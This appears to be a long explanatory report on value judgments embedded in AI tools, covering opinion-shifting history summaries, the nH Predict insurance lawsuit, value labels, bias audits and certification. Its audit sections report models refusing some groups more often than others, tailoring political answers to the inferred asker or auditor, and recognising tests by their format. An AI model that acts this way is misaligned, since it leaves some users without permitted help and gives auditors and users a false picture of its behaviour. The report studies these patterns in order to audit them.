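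| What the model received besides the facts | Change in agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| The four steps | +2.0 points (not significant) |
| Passages from the guide | +7.3 |
| A structured map of the doctrine | +14.3 |
| Passages and map, side by side | +17.2 |
| Passages and map, worked into an outline | +22.7 |

Requiring models to reason from doctrine without supplying it therefore had no clear effect. Supplying the doctrine helped, but not always. With passages from the guide, GPT-4o improved from about ten correct rulings out of 13 to all 13, but GPT-5 at high reasoning fell from about eleven to seven. Higher scores for legal reasoning, as judged by other models, were associated with only modestly better predictions.

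The models may have improved partly because they had access to the rulings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 finished training before the court decided the cases, and both still improved when given passages from the guide. But the guide is a 2025 edition and could in principle discuss some of the same rulings. The training data for GPT-5, which wrote the outlines, may also have included the rulings.

The larger problem is that a model can agree with the court and still be ideologically biased. In these cases the court weighs the right to protest against interests such as public order and the flow of traffic, and informed people disagree about that balance. A model that matches the court more often has adopted the court's balance. A clerk working for that court is required to do the same, since the court has the authority to decide. But agreement with the court does not show how the model would answer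 in cases that precedent leaves open, where bias would have the most influence. A more direct test would describe the same banned march twice, once with left-wing marchers and once with right-wing ones, and check whether supplying the doctrine narrows the gap between the two answers.

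## What happens when people rely on a tool's built-in norms

An embedded norm matters only if it changes what people think or do. A randomised experiment has measured such a change in readers' opinions. A US lawsuit that has not yet reached trial concerns whether a tool's norm has also determined how much care patients receive.

### Opinions after reading an AI summary

A historical summary can change readers' opinions even when all its facts are correct. Shu, Karell and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They chose 1,912 participants to match the US population on several characteristics. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 campaign by university students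 for courses on the histories and cultures of students of color.

Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries, and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o, which wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

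| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. All three differences were statistically significant but small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries will be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. The figure for the liberal version is 58%. The default summaries only moved the average from just below 3.5, the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", to just above it, though the paper describes this as a move from a moderate stance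 towards a somewhat liberal one.

The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, whom it moved by 0.17 points. The default version had no significant effect within any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. This finding is hard to reconcile with the result for all readers together, which is roughly an average of the three groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deliberate framing changes opinions, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o's default framing does.

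Wikipedia's editors also have to choose what to emphasise, so comparing GPT-4o's default summaries with Wikipedia cannot show how far they are from a neutral account. The participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and the effect may have faded within days. But a pupil who uses the same tutor all year will read far more than two summaries. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, so small effects could add up.

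### Recommendations to professionals

Doctors, teachers and judges are supposed to check a recommendation before they act on it. If a task has a known answer, researchers can test whether they do by showing some doctors a wrong diagnosis and counting how many adopt it. But in the psychiatric hold case, neither option is simply wrong, so researchers would have to recommend the hold to a random half of the doctors and discharge to the other half. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second then chose the hold, the recommendation would have determined the choice of about one doctor in five.

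Common safeguards may not help much in such cases. A warning that the tool makes mistakes prompts the doctor to look for an error that may not exist. An explanation could even make the recommendation more persuasive, since the models in the ValuePrism study tended to give more space to the principles that favoured their choice. A note that physicians disagree about the case would be more relevant, but researchers would need to test whether it has any effect.

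When professionals' decisions change after they start using a tool, it can be hard to tell why. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool that the insurer UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021 for deciding whether to authorise care. Minutes of a company meeting recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but denials would also rise if reviewers gave too much weight to whatever the tool pointed out. To tell the difference, the company would have needed independent doctors to judge the same cases without the tool.

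Employers can also pressure professionals to follow a tool. A nurse who thinks a prediction is wrong for her patient may still act on it if her manager judges her by how closely she follows the tool.

### nH Predict: from a prediction to a rule

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They cover medically necessary stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital, but generally only for up to 100 days per period of illness. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for insurers using a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last.

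An estimate of a patient's length of stay becomes a norm when someone treats it as how long the patient should stay. Suppose patients with a certain fracture stay 20 days on average, but some need 12 and others 35. An insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would cut off everyone who recovers slowly. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, and the estimate would then carry those earlier cost decisions over to new patients.

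Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's estate and other patients or their representatives are suing UnitedHealth Group and hope to represent everyone in the same position.

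In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is the main factor in how much care a patient gets, and that the company forces its nurses and doctors to follow the tool exactly. UnitedHealth replies that physicians made the decisions to deny coverage.

Potter, a critic of health insurers, also reports that the complaint against the company alleges about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, although only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% covers only appealed denials, so it can't establish the tool's error rate, although people often quote it that way. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably also more likely to appeal.

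The second claim comes from the news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, staff could have balanced long stays against short ones, but they would still have had a reason to end some stays early.

UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging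 care at home, and to help schedule reviews of whether a stay is still necessary. The company says that the final schedule depends on the coordinators' clinical judgment.

Even on this account, the prediction can affect patients. At a review, a coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a physician who may end it, so an earlier review can mean an earlier denial. How much this matters depends on how often physicians disagree with the tool.

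The Senate staff report adds official figures, but they are not enough to answer that question. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The report calls its data troubling regardless of whether technology or human discretion led to the decisions. The figures also cover requests for advance approval, whereas the named plaintiffs' cases are about stays that had already begun.

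No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which concern whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' judgment. The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines.

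On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth Group to amend its defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the main allegations and points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action. Under the schedule the magistrate judge set in May (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but that date may change.

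The lawsuit may establish who made the decisions, but it is unlikely to settle how much care a slow-healing patient should get. If physicians reviewed every case and almost always agreed with the prediction, the company might have kept its promise even though in practice the prediction was treated as a rule. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that the company broke its contract, but the predicted stays could still have been long enough.

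### One view in place of many

nH Predict's influence does not stop at one insurer. According to Potter, naviHealth also served Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit. A patient who changed insurers to escape the tool could therefore have met it again.

Human professionals normally differ somewhat in their advice. Suppose 25 physicians split 18 to 7 over a treatment, a typical level of disagreement in the ValuePrism study. A patient who consulted two of them at random would hear conflicting advice 42% of the time, and one who consulted three would hear both views 63% of the time. If every clinic used the same model, and it gave the same answer each time, as most of the models in that study usually did, a patient who sought a second or third opinion would hear the same advice again.

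A pupil has several history teachers over the years, and one may stress what another leaves out. A single AI tutor could repeat the same emphasis every year. Disagreement among judges can draw a higher court's attention to a difficult question.

Variety also helps people discover mistakes. If one hospital operates early and another waits, researchers can compare how their patients do. When every hospital follows the same recommendation, researchers have nothing to compare it with, and a bad recommendation may last longer and harm more people.

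The main objection is that variation among human decision-makers is often unfair. Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes should not get different care because different doctors were on duty. A defendant has reason to complain if a judge treats him more harshly for seeming unlikeable, and Posner and Saran's work suggests that this happens.

Insurers vary too. A 2026 letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, cites a government inspector general's finding that Humana denied 72% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The inspector general could not tell why some insurers' rates were so much higher. Differences between patients may explain some of the gap, but few people would consider the rest a healthy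 difference of opinion.

The strength of this objection depends on the decision. Defendants cannot choose their judge, so for them variation is mostly luck, and a common rule is fairer if it is public and a court or legislature can change it. Patients can sometimes choose a doctor whose outlook they share. They may also want different things, in which case giving everyone the same care is not equal treatment in any useful sense. Using several AI models would bring back some variety, but the advice a patient received would depend on which software the hospital had bought.

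### The patient's part in the decision

In shared decision-making, a widely accepted ideal in medicine, the doctor explains the options, the patient says what matters to her, and they choose together. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that tools with fixed values threaten this ideal. As Gundersen and Bærøe summarise her view, such tools can deprive patients of their own value judgments and of treatment options.

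For example, one patient may accept serious side effects for a few more months of life, while another would rather have less time and feel better. Ranking treatments by expected survival favors the first patient's preference. The second patient may never hear about the treatment she would have chosen, especially if her doctor treats the ranking as a purely medical finding.

The problem is worse if the doctor cannot tell how the tool reached its recommendation, because then she can only ask the patient to trust it. Gundersen and Bærøe see this as a return to paternalism.

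A doctor can add the patient's values afterwards if the tool reports survival and side effects separately for each treatment, but not if it shows only the treatment it ranks first.

Others want developers to build the right values into the tool. Gundersen and Bærøe quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who propose fixing algorithms "from the inside" by giving them precise definitions of values such as fairness and privacy. This approach could prevent a tool from revealing a patient's records, since nearly all patients want privacy. But it does little to answer McDougall, because a developer cannot know in advance whether the next patient will prefer a longer life or fewer side effects.

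For most medical AI, Gundersen and Bærøe favour collaboration between developers, doctors and other affected people. They want a broader public debate about technology that would fundamentally change the conditions for shared decision-making. Doctors who join a design team could point out which choices the tool should leave open. But a team can also agree on a value and fix it in the tool, which gives the patient no more choice, however many people were consulted.

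Another reply is that human doctors have always brought their own values to the consultation, and some never ask what the patient wants. A chatbot that asked about side effects before recommending anything would improve on such a doctor. McDougall's argument is therefore weaker against tools that ask about a patient's preferences and adjust their advice than against tools that cannot take those preferences into account.

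Some patients would rather leave the decision to an expert. Shared decision-making can allow for this, because a patient may tell her doctor to choose. But she can only hand over the decision if she knows there is one to make, and she may not learn that from a tool that shows a single recommendation.

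## How to test a tool for contested norms

Most tests of AI tools measure accuracy by comparing a tool's answers with an answer key. The key might be biopsy results for a cancer detector or correct solutions for a maths tutor, but a contested question has no answer key.

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, 2026) describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and has eaten no better over the past 24 hours, though her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% stressed the duty to protect her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed, with answers ranging from placing the tube to deferring to the patient or watching and waiting. Some mentioned liability.

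If a tester treated the majority's answer as correct, 47% of the clinicians would fail the question. Over 50 cases with similar splits, a tool that always sided with the majority would score 100% and look better than almost any clinician, although nearly half of the clinicians would disagree with it on each case. Past decisions in medical records make a poor answer key too. Goldberg and colleagues point out that records also reflect hospitals' financial incentives, work pressures and an incomplete understanding of what patients wanted.

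The alternative is to describe the position a tool takes and then compare it with the positions of identified groups. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) took the first step for diabetes by asking five commercial models to compare pairs of invented glucose records. If one record shows fewer highs but more dangerous lows, the model's choice indicates which problem it treats as worse.

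Testers need a measure of distance to compare a tool with groups of people. When the possible answers have a natural order, they can use the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to make two sets match, multiplied by how far they would move. Suppose a tool always recommends an immediate scan for back pain. Of the doctors asked, 50% agree, 30% would wait a month and 20% would not scan at all. The tool's distance from the doctors is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 steps. If 20% of patients want the scan now, 30% would wait and 50% want none, its distance from the patients is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 steps. The tool is closer to the doctors, but that does not mean the doctors are right.

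### An audit step by step

In an audit, a system's maker or someone else checks the system against stated criteria. In the following invented example, a school district audits an AI history tutor.

1. Name the norm as a question with at least two defensible answers, and check that no law or policy already settles it. The district asks whether the tutor should withhold accounts of wartime violence from a student who came to the country as a refugee. Some teachers want to protect a child who may have lived through something similar. Others think a refusal treats her as fragile and leaves her knowing less than her classmates.
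2. Write cases on which experts divide, try them out on experts, and drop any on which nearly everyone agrees. The set should also be balanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz. Someone who mildly agreed with everything would therefore come out slightly right of centre.
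3. Choose the reference panel, give it the same cases, and publish who is on it. The panel needs to be fairly large. If 53 of 100 randomly chosen clinicians favour a feeding tube, the share among all clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 63%.
4. Test the product that students will use, with its hidden instructions, documents and student profiles, rather than the underlying model.
5. Repeat each query, using several wordings and several kinds of user.
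6. Report the spread of answers, the uncertainty in each figure, and a separate comparison with each group on the panel. A single average could hide the fact that a tutor refuses every question about one war and none about another.

### A worked example

The district runs a paired-prompt audit, in which it sends the tutor the same request twice with one detail changed. It writes 100 questions about wars and sends each one with two student profiles that differ only in whether they describe the student as a refugee.

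| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The tutor answers both students | 70 |
| It refuses only the refugee | 18 |
| It refuses only the other student | 6 |
| It refuses both | 6 |

The tutor refuses the refugee 24 times and the other student 12 times, a gap of 12 percentage points. Only the 24 pairs in which the students got different treatment contribute to the gap. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one set of questions to another, is

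√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)²/100)/100 = 0.0475, or 4.75 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, from 2.7 to 21.3 points. The district can be fairly confident that the tutor refuses refugees more often, but the true gap could be small or very large. To halve the interval's width, the district would need about 400 questions.

Some pairs would differ even if the profile had no effect, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. But those differences should fall about equally in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Running each question ten times would reduce this random variation, but the sample would still be 100 questions, not 1,000, so the district should average the ten runs for each question before it calculates the interval.

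Suppose the history teachers on the panel would, on average, refuse to answer four of the questions for a refugee student, and refugee parents would refuse 20. The tutor refused 24, which is much closer to the parents' number. The district still has to decide whose view the tutor should follow.

### Refusals that disappear from the score

An auditor who compared only the content of the tutor's answers would have had to drop 30 of the 100 pairs, including every pair that showed the gap. Many bias audits discard refusals because a one-line refusal gives a scoring program little to assess.

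In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and others asked what it would do about matters such as housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 refused. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about feelings when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. For prompts about actions, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

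The researchers then put the refusals back and applied seven scoring methods, but none identified the gap. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so the group that Llama refused more often could appear to be treated better. Without the refusals, one model used as a judge had flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03. A dictionary of hurtful words showed a larger gap, but only because it listed "can", which the program found in "I can't".

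The researchers' original search for refusals missed 20 of them because "can't" was written with a curly apostrophe. Leaving those 20 out would have made Llama's refusal rate in the second set seem only 1.15 times as high for North Koreans, when it was 1.76 times as high.

The study cannot show how common such gaps are in commercial tools, and Llama may have been responding to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality. But any audit that discards refusals would miss such gaps. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside its content scores, with a third category for answers that begin with a disclaimer.

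### Unstable answers and leaked cases

A single run can miss refusals too. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma as if they were each of 627 invented women. In three runs, one small Llama model refused at least once for 107 of the women but all three times for only 17. It refused more often when the woman was aged 15 to 18, had not finished high school or was very religious.

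The wording of a prompt also affects the results. Sharma and colleagues told the models to answer as a "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman". When they removed this phrase, the main patterns remained, but some became stronger or weaker. The problem was more serious in Purushothama and colleagues' tests on insurance disputes, where models rarely kept the same verdict across nine question formats. An auditor who tries several wordings should therefore publish the results for all of them.

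Auditors can also build their own assumptions into the questions. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by using a questionnaire that other researchers had validated on 627 US women. Its wording and scoring were fixed before the audit began, and the models' answers could be compared with the women's. For example, Black women in that sample had worried less about being judged than White women had, but four of the five models in the main analysis attributed more of this worry to Black women.

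Published test cases may end up in the training text of later models, which is why Goldberg and colleagues want to replace the cases in their test periodically. A contested case has no correct answer to memorise, but a model could still learn which answer a panel or a customer prefers. Auditors can check for this by keeping some cases secret. If a tool respects a patient's refusal in 90% of the published cases and 60% of similar secret ones, the published result is a poor guide to how the tool will behave.

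### Models that adapt to the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's political answers depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to 14% to 43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85% to 93%.

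The researchers also asked the models who was likely to be sending the questions that didn't state the asker's identity. In 94% of replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple-choice. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to the kind of person it infers is auditing it.

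The experiment is strong evidence that models adapt to a stated political identity, but weaker evidence that they treat auditors differently from ordinary users. When the asker was a student doing civics homework, the answers were almost the same as when no identity was given. When the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers shifted slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. The models may also have interpreted "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one, which the researchers accept as a partial explanation for the shift.

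The district's test of the history tutor should therefore include some students who reveal their politics, as a teenager might by mentioning what her father thinks about a war. A test with anonymous questions will not detect whether the tutor changes its account to suit her.

### Who chooses the panel

A tool can look ordinary or extreme depending on the panel it is compared with. Isaac Kohane's Human Values Project compares models' decisions with those of people in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, according to Harvard Magazine.

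Matching a panel is not always desirable. Sharma and colleagues used the 627 women as a reference, but they point out that a supportive health chatbot should not be designed to reproduce the stigma those women reported.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice of auditors in Hawaiʻi, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In 2025, the researchers held four workshops with 22 public school educators and showed them chatbot outputs. One was a maths puzzle for Honolulu fifth-graders about friends picking pineapples. Most of the educators found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, and some suggested using taro, a traditional crop, instead. But some participants in one workshop saw no bias in it.

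The educators also differed in what they knew, so if every vote counted equally, those who recognised a mistake could be outvoted. In one workshop, participants looked at a faulty AI image of an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and said they had never heard of one. A panel of such teachers might have approved the image. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop thought that new arrivals from the mainland would use it "without thinking twice".

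The educators proposed three kinds of auditing tool. One would trace a source back to its author and the author's own teachers, because Hawaiian stories and proverbs often have several versions and no definitive one. Another would show which perspectives an answer includes and omits. The third would let teachers and students flag problems. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser extension, in which less experienced users could refer doubtful answers to more experienced members of the community. Someone would have to review those answers, and the educators already worried about the time they would spend checking AI output.

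Workshop participants disagreed about who should run the tool. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government or political involvement, and those in a third preferred to let each school decide. Each arrangement could produce a different panel and so a different verdict on the same tutor.

Publishing separate results for different groups would at least keep a majority's view from hiding a minority's. But the panel would also be judging some things that are not contested norms. ChatGPT's short account of Captain Cook's visit to Hawaiʻi left out the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Zhao and colleagues warn that calling such an omission a difference of perspective understates the problem.

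### The "Values In the Model" label

The feeding-tube case comes from a proposal to give medical AI tools a value label, a published description of how a tool tends to resolve conflicts between values. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the proposal is part of the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare project, and Kohane led the paper on it.

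Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the need for a label with a 60-year-old man who has lower back pain. An AI tool at a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI, which could rule out rare but serious conditions and also brings in money. An insurer's tool recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so neither the man nor his doctor can tell from the advice alone that money influenced it.

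To fill in the labels, Goldberg and colleagues would build a large library of short cases in which values conflict. The people who develop and answer the cases would include clinicians from different specialties, patients from different backgrounds, insurers, healthcare leaders, public health experts, ethicists and policymakers. The label would then report how a tool's answers compare with each group's. It might show that the tool's answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

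Other entries would show whether the tool favours aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it favours autonomy or preventing harm, and whether it favours saving resources. Developers would have to disclose whether they deliberately trained or instructed the tool to favour one side, for example by recommending more procedures. The label would also separate decisions about money and resources from decisions about an individual patient's preferences.

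*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides some first data for such labels. Basu gave four models two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort, and had them rate their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). When the patient had stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 in the chest discomfort case and 3 in the cancer case, so a label may need a separate entry for each branch of medicine.

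Basu then added statements from the patient, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, about 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. (The paper also gives a figure of 3% to 7%, which does not fit its own data.) Readers would therefore learn very little from a label stating only that a tool "considers the patient's values".

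A small change is not always a failure, because a recommendation that already scores 2 has little room to become more cautious. The study covered two cases, ran each prompt once and relied on the models' own ratings, so it is better evidence that testers can fill in a label than of what any model's label should contain.

### Whether a label would work

People seem to want labels. *Building Trust* (2026) reports that members of the public in a deliberative study in Michigan strongly supported labels for health AI and emphasised transparency, privacy, equity and safety. But people who support labels after an organised discussion may not read them in a waiting room.

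Unlike a shopper comparing cereal labels, a patient usually cannot choose the hospital's software. The most likely readers of a label are the people who buy software for hospitals, and they may prefer a tool that saves money even if patients would not. A doctor may have only ten minutes for the whole appointment, so noting disagreement among clinicians beside the recommendation would probably be more useful than a full label elsewhere.

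Developers may also have little reason to publish one. From January 2025, US rules required certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offered, such as who paid for the tool and its known limits. A rule finalised in October 2026 ended that requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

If labels did influence sales, developers would train their models to get good ones. This could benefit a hospital that wants a tool to respect patients' refusals, for example. But a developer could also train a model on the library's cases and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Secret cases would help prevent this, though less so if a model can recognise a test by its format, as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study often did. Tests written like ordinary messages from doctors would be harder to recognise.

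A label can also go out of date, as GPT-5.2's ValuePrism profile did when OpenAI released a successor, so testers would have to repeat their work after each major update. Goldberg and colleagues also want a system called MEDLOG to record what AI tools do in practice, along with the clinical context. A hospital could then check whether its tool orders scans for back pain about as often as the label suggested.

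## What assurance and certification can establish about a value choice

A company that sells an AI history tutor may want to convince schools that the tutor is fair. Assurance is the evidence and argument used to justify confidence that a system meets stated requirements. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Neither can begin until someone has stated the requirements, and people who disagree about how to teach history will probably disagree about what the requirements should be.

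### Four things to examine

An examiner can look at the company, the tutor, one school's use of it, or the effect on pupils.

| Object | What an examiner might check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The company has a policy on disputed history and reviews it every year | What the tutor tells pupils |
| Product | The tutor names the main views in 95% of test answers | Whether it still does so with a school's own instructions |
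| Deployment | One school's version follows that school's rules | Whether the rules are good, and what pupils learn |
| Outcome | After a year, pupils can explain the main views | Whether schools should aim for that |

A well-run company may deliberately build a slanted tutor for customers who want one. GPT-4's account of secession changed when researchers told it to follow certain states' standards, so a certificate for a tutor as sold may not hold once a school has set it up. Parents probably care most about the effect on pupils, but measuring that takes months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

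### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards body ISO describes as the first international standard for AI management systems, covers the policies and procedures by which organisations manage their development, provision or use of AI. An AI tutoring company could meet such a standard by assessing the risk of slanted answers, putting a manager in charge of that risk, and recording and acting on complaints. Another company could do all this just as carefully with the opposite policy on what counts as a slanted answer, and both could hold the same certificate.

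A certified company may describe its certificate accurately and still leave a buyer with the wrong impression. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Amazon's cloud business is certified, meaning that an independent third party has confirmed it "is taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities". This concerns management, so a school whose AI tutor runs on Amazon's computers learns nothing from it about the tutor's answers. Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard's concept of an organisation is flexible, so a company may certify a single department.

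A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. ISO published it in July 2025 as an addition to its general rules for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers how much time an audit needs, how to choose the audit team, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the standard is needed because the market is new and certifiers' staff therefore need specific competence criteria.

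Accreditation bodies check the certifiers in turn. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, has accredited BSI to certify organisations to the standard. UKAS therefore checks BSI, BSI checks the tutor company's management, and the company checks its tutor. Better auditors make it more likely that the company follows its own procedures, but nobody in this chain has to decide whether the company's policy on disputed history is good.

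### Auditing against criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The criteria must be public and specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. Auditors need standard training and accreditation, and they must publish at least part of the results.

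In Lam and colleagues' version, the company runs its own tests and submits the evidence, and the auditor checks it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue that this helps auditors stay impartial, since auditors who had run the tests would be judging their own work. They also accept that auditors who test a system directly are less likely to approve it without proper scrutiny.

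Their example is a New York City law, passed in 2021, that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The company must publish impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. With the tool's help, an employer interviews 50 of the men and 45 of the women, then hires 10 men and 6 women. The ratio for women is

- 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 if the audit counts interviews
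- 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 if it counts hires

Both figures are correct. Someone could defend counting interviews, because people make the final decision, or counting hires, because applicants want a job, not an interview. The criteria require the company to justify its choice, and the auditor then judges whether it is appropriate.

The auditors also wrote most of the criteria. The only content the law explicitly requires in an audit is an analysis of impact ratios, but Lam and colleagues added six criteria on governance and risk assessment, based partly on their own experience. One of these requires the company to have a party who is accountable for the risk of bias and has real influence over changes to the product. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a firm that sells these audits. The additions don't look self-serving, because a client who finds them burdensome can go to a less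 demanding auditor. Lam and colleagues warn about this practice, which accountants call opinion shopping. The law gives employers little reason to choose a strict auditor, since a tool does not have to pass. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 still complies if the audit is less than a year old.

The criterion "presents disputed questions fairly" would be too vague for auditing a history tutor, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions. "Names at least two views on each of these 40 questions in 95% of answers" would be precise enough, but whoever chose the 40 questions and settled on two views has also decided much of what fairness means. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with statistical definitions of fairness, on which experts disagree. They cite an international standard under which suitable criteria should be neutral, which is hard to achieve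 when the dispute is about the criteria themselves.

### An assurance case for a history tutor

Safety engineers use assurance cases to show that a system such as an aircraft will be acceptably safe. An assurance case consists of a claim about a particular system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to the claim that a use of AI is ethically acceptable, with a robot taxi service as its example. *Fair by design* (2024) applies the method to the claim that a clinical decision tool is fair, and supports that claim with narrower ones.

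Here is a short invented case for the claim "this tutor presents disputed historical questions fairly".

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tutor names every view that many historians hold | Two teachers checked 400 answers to 40 disputed questions, and 388 passed (97%) |
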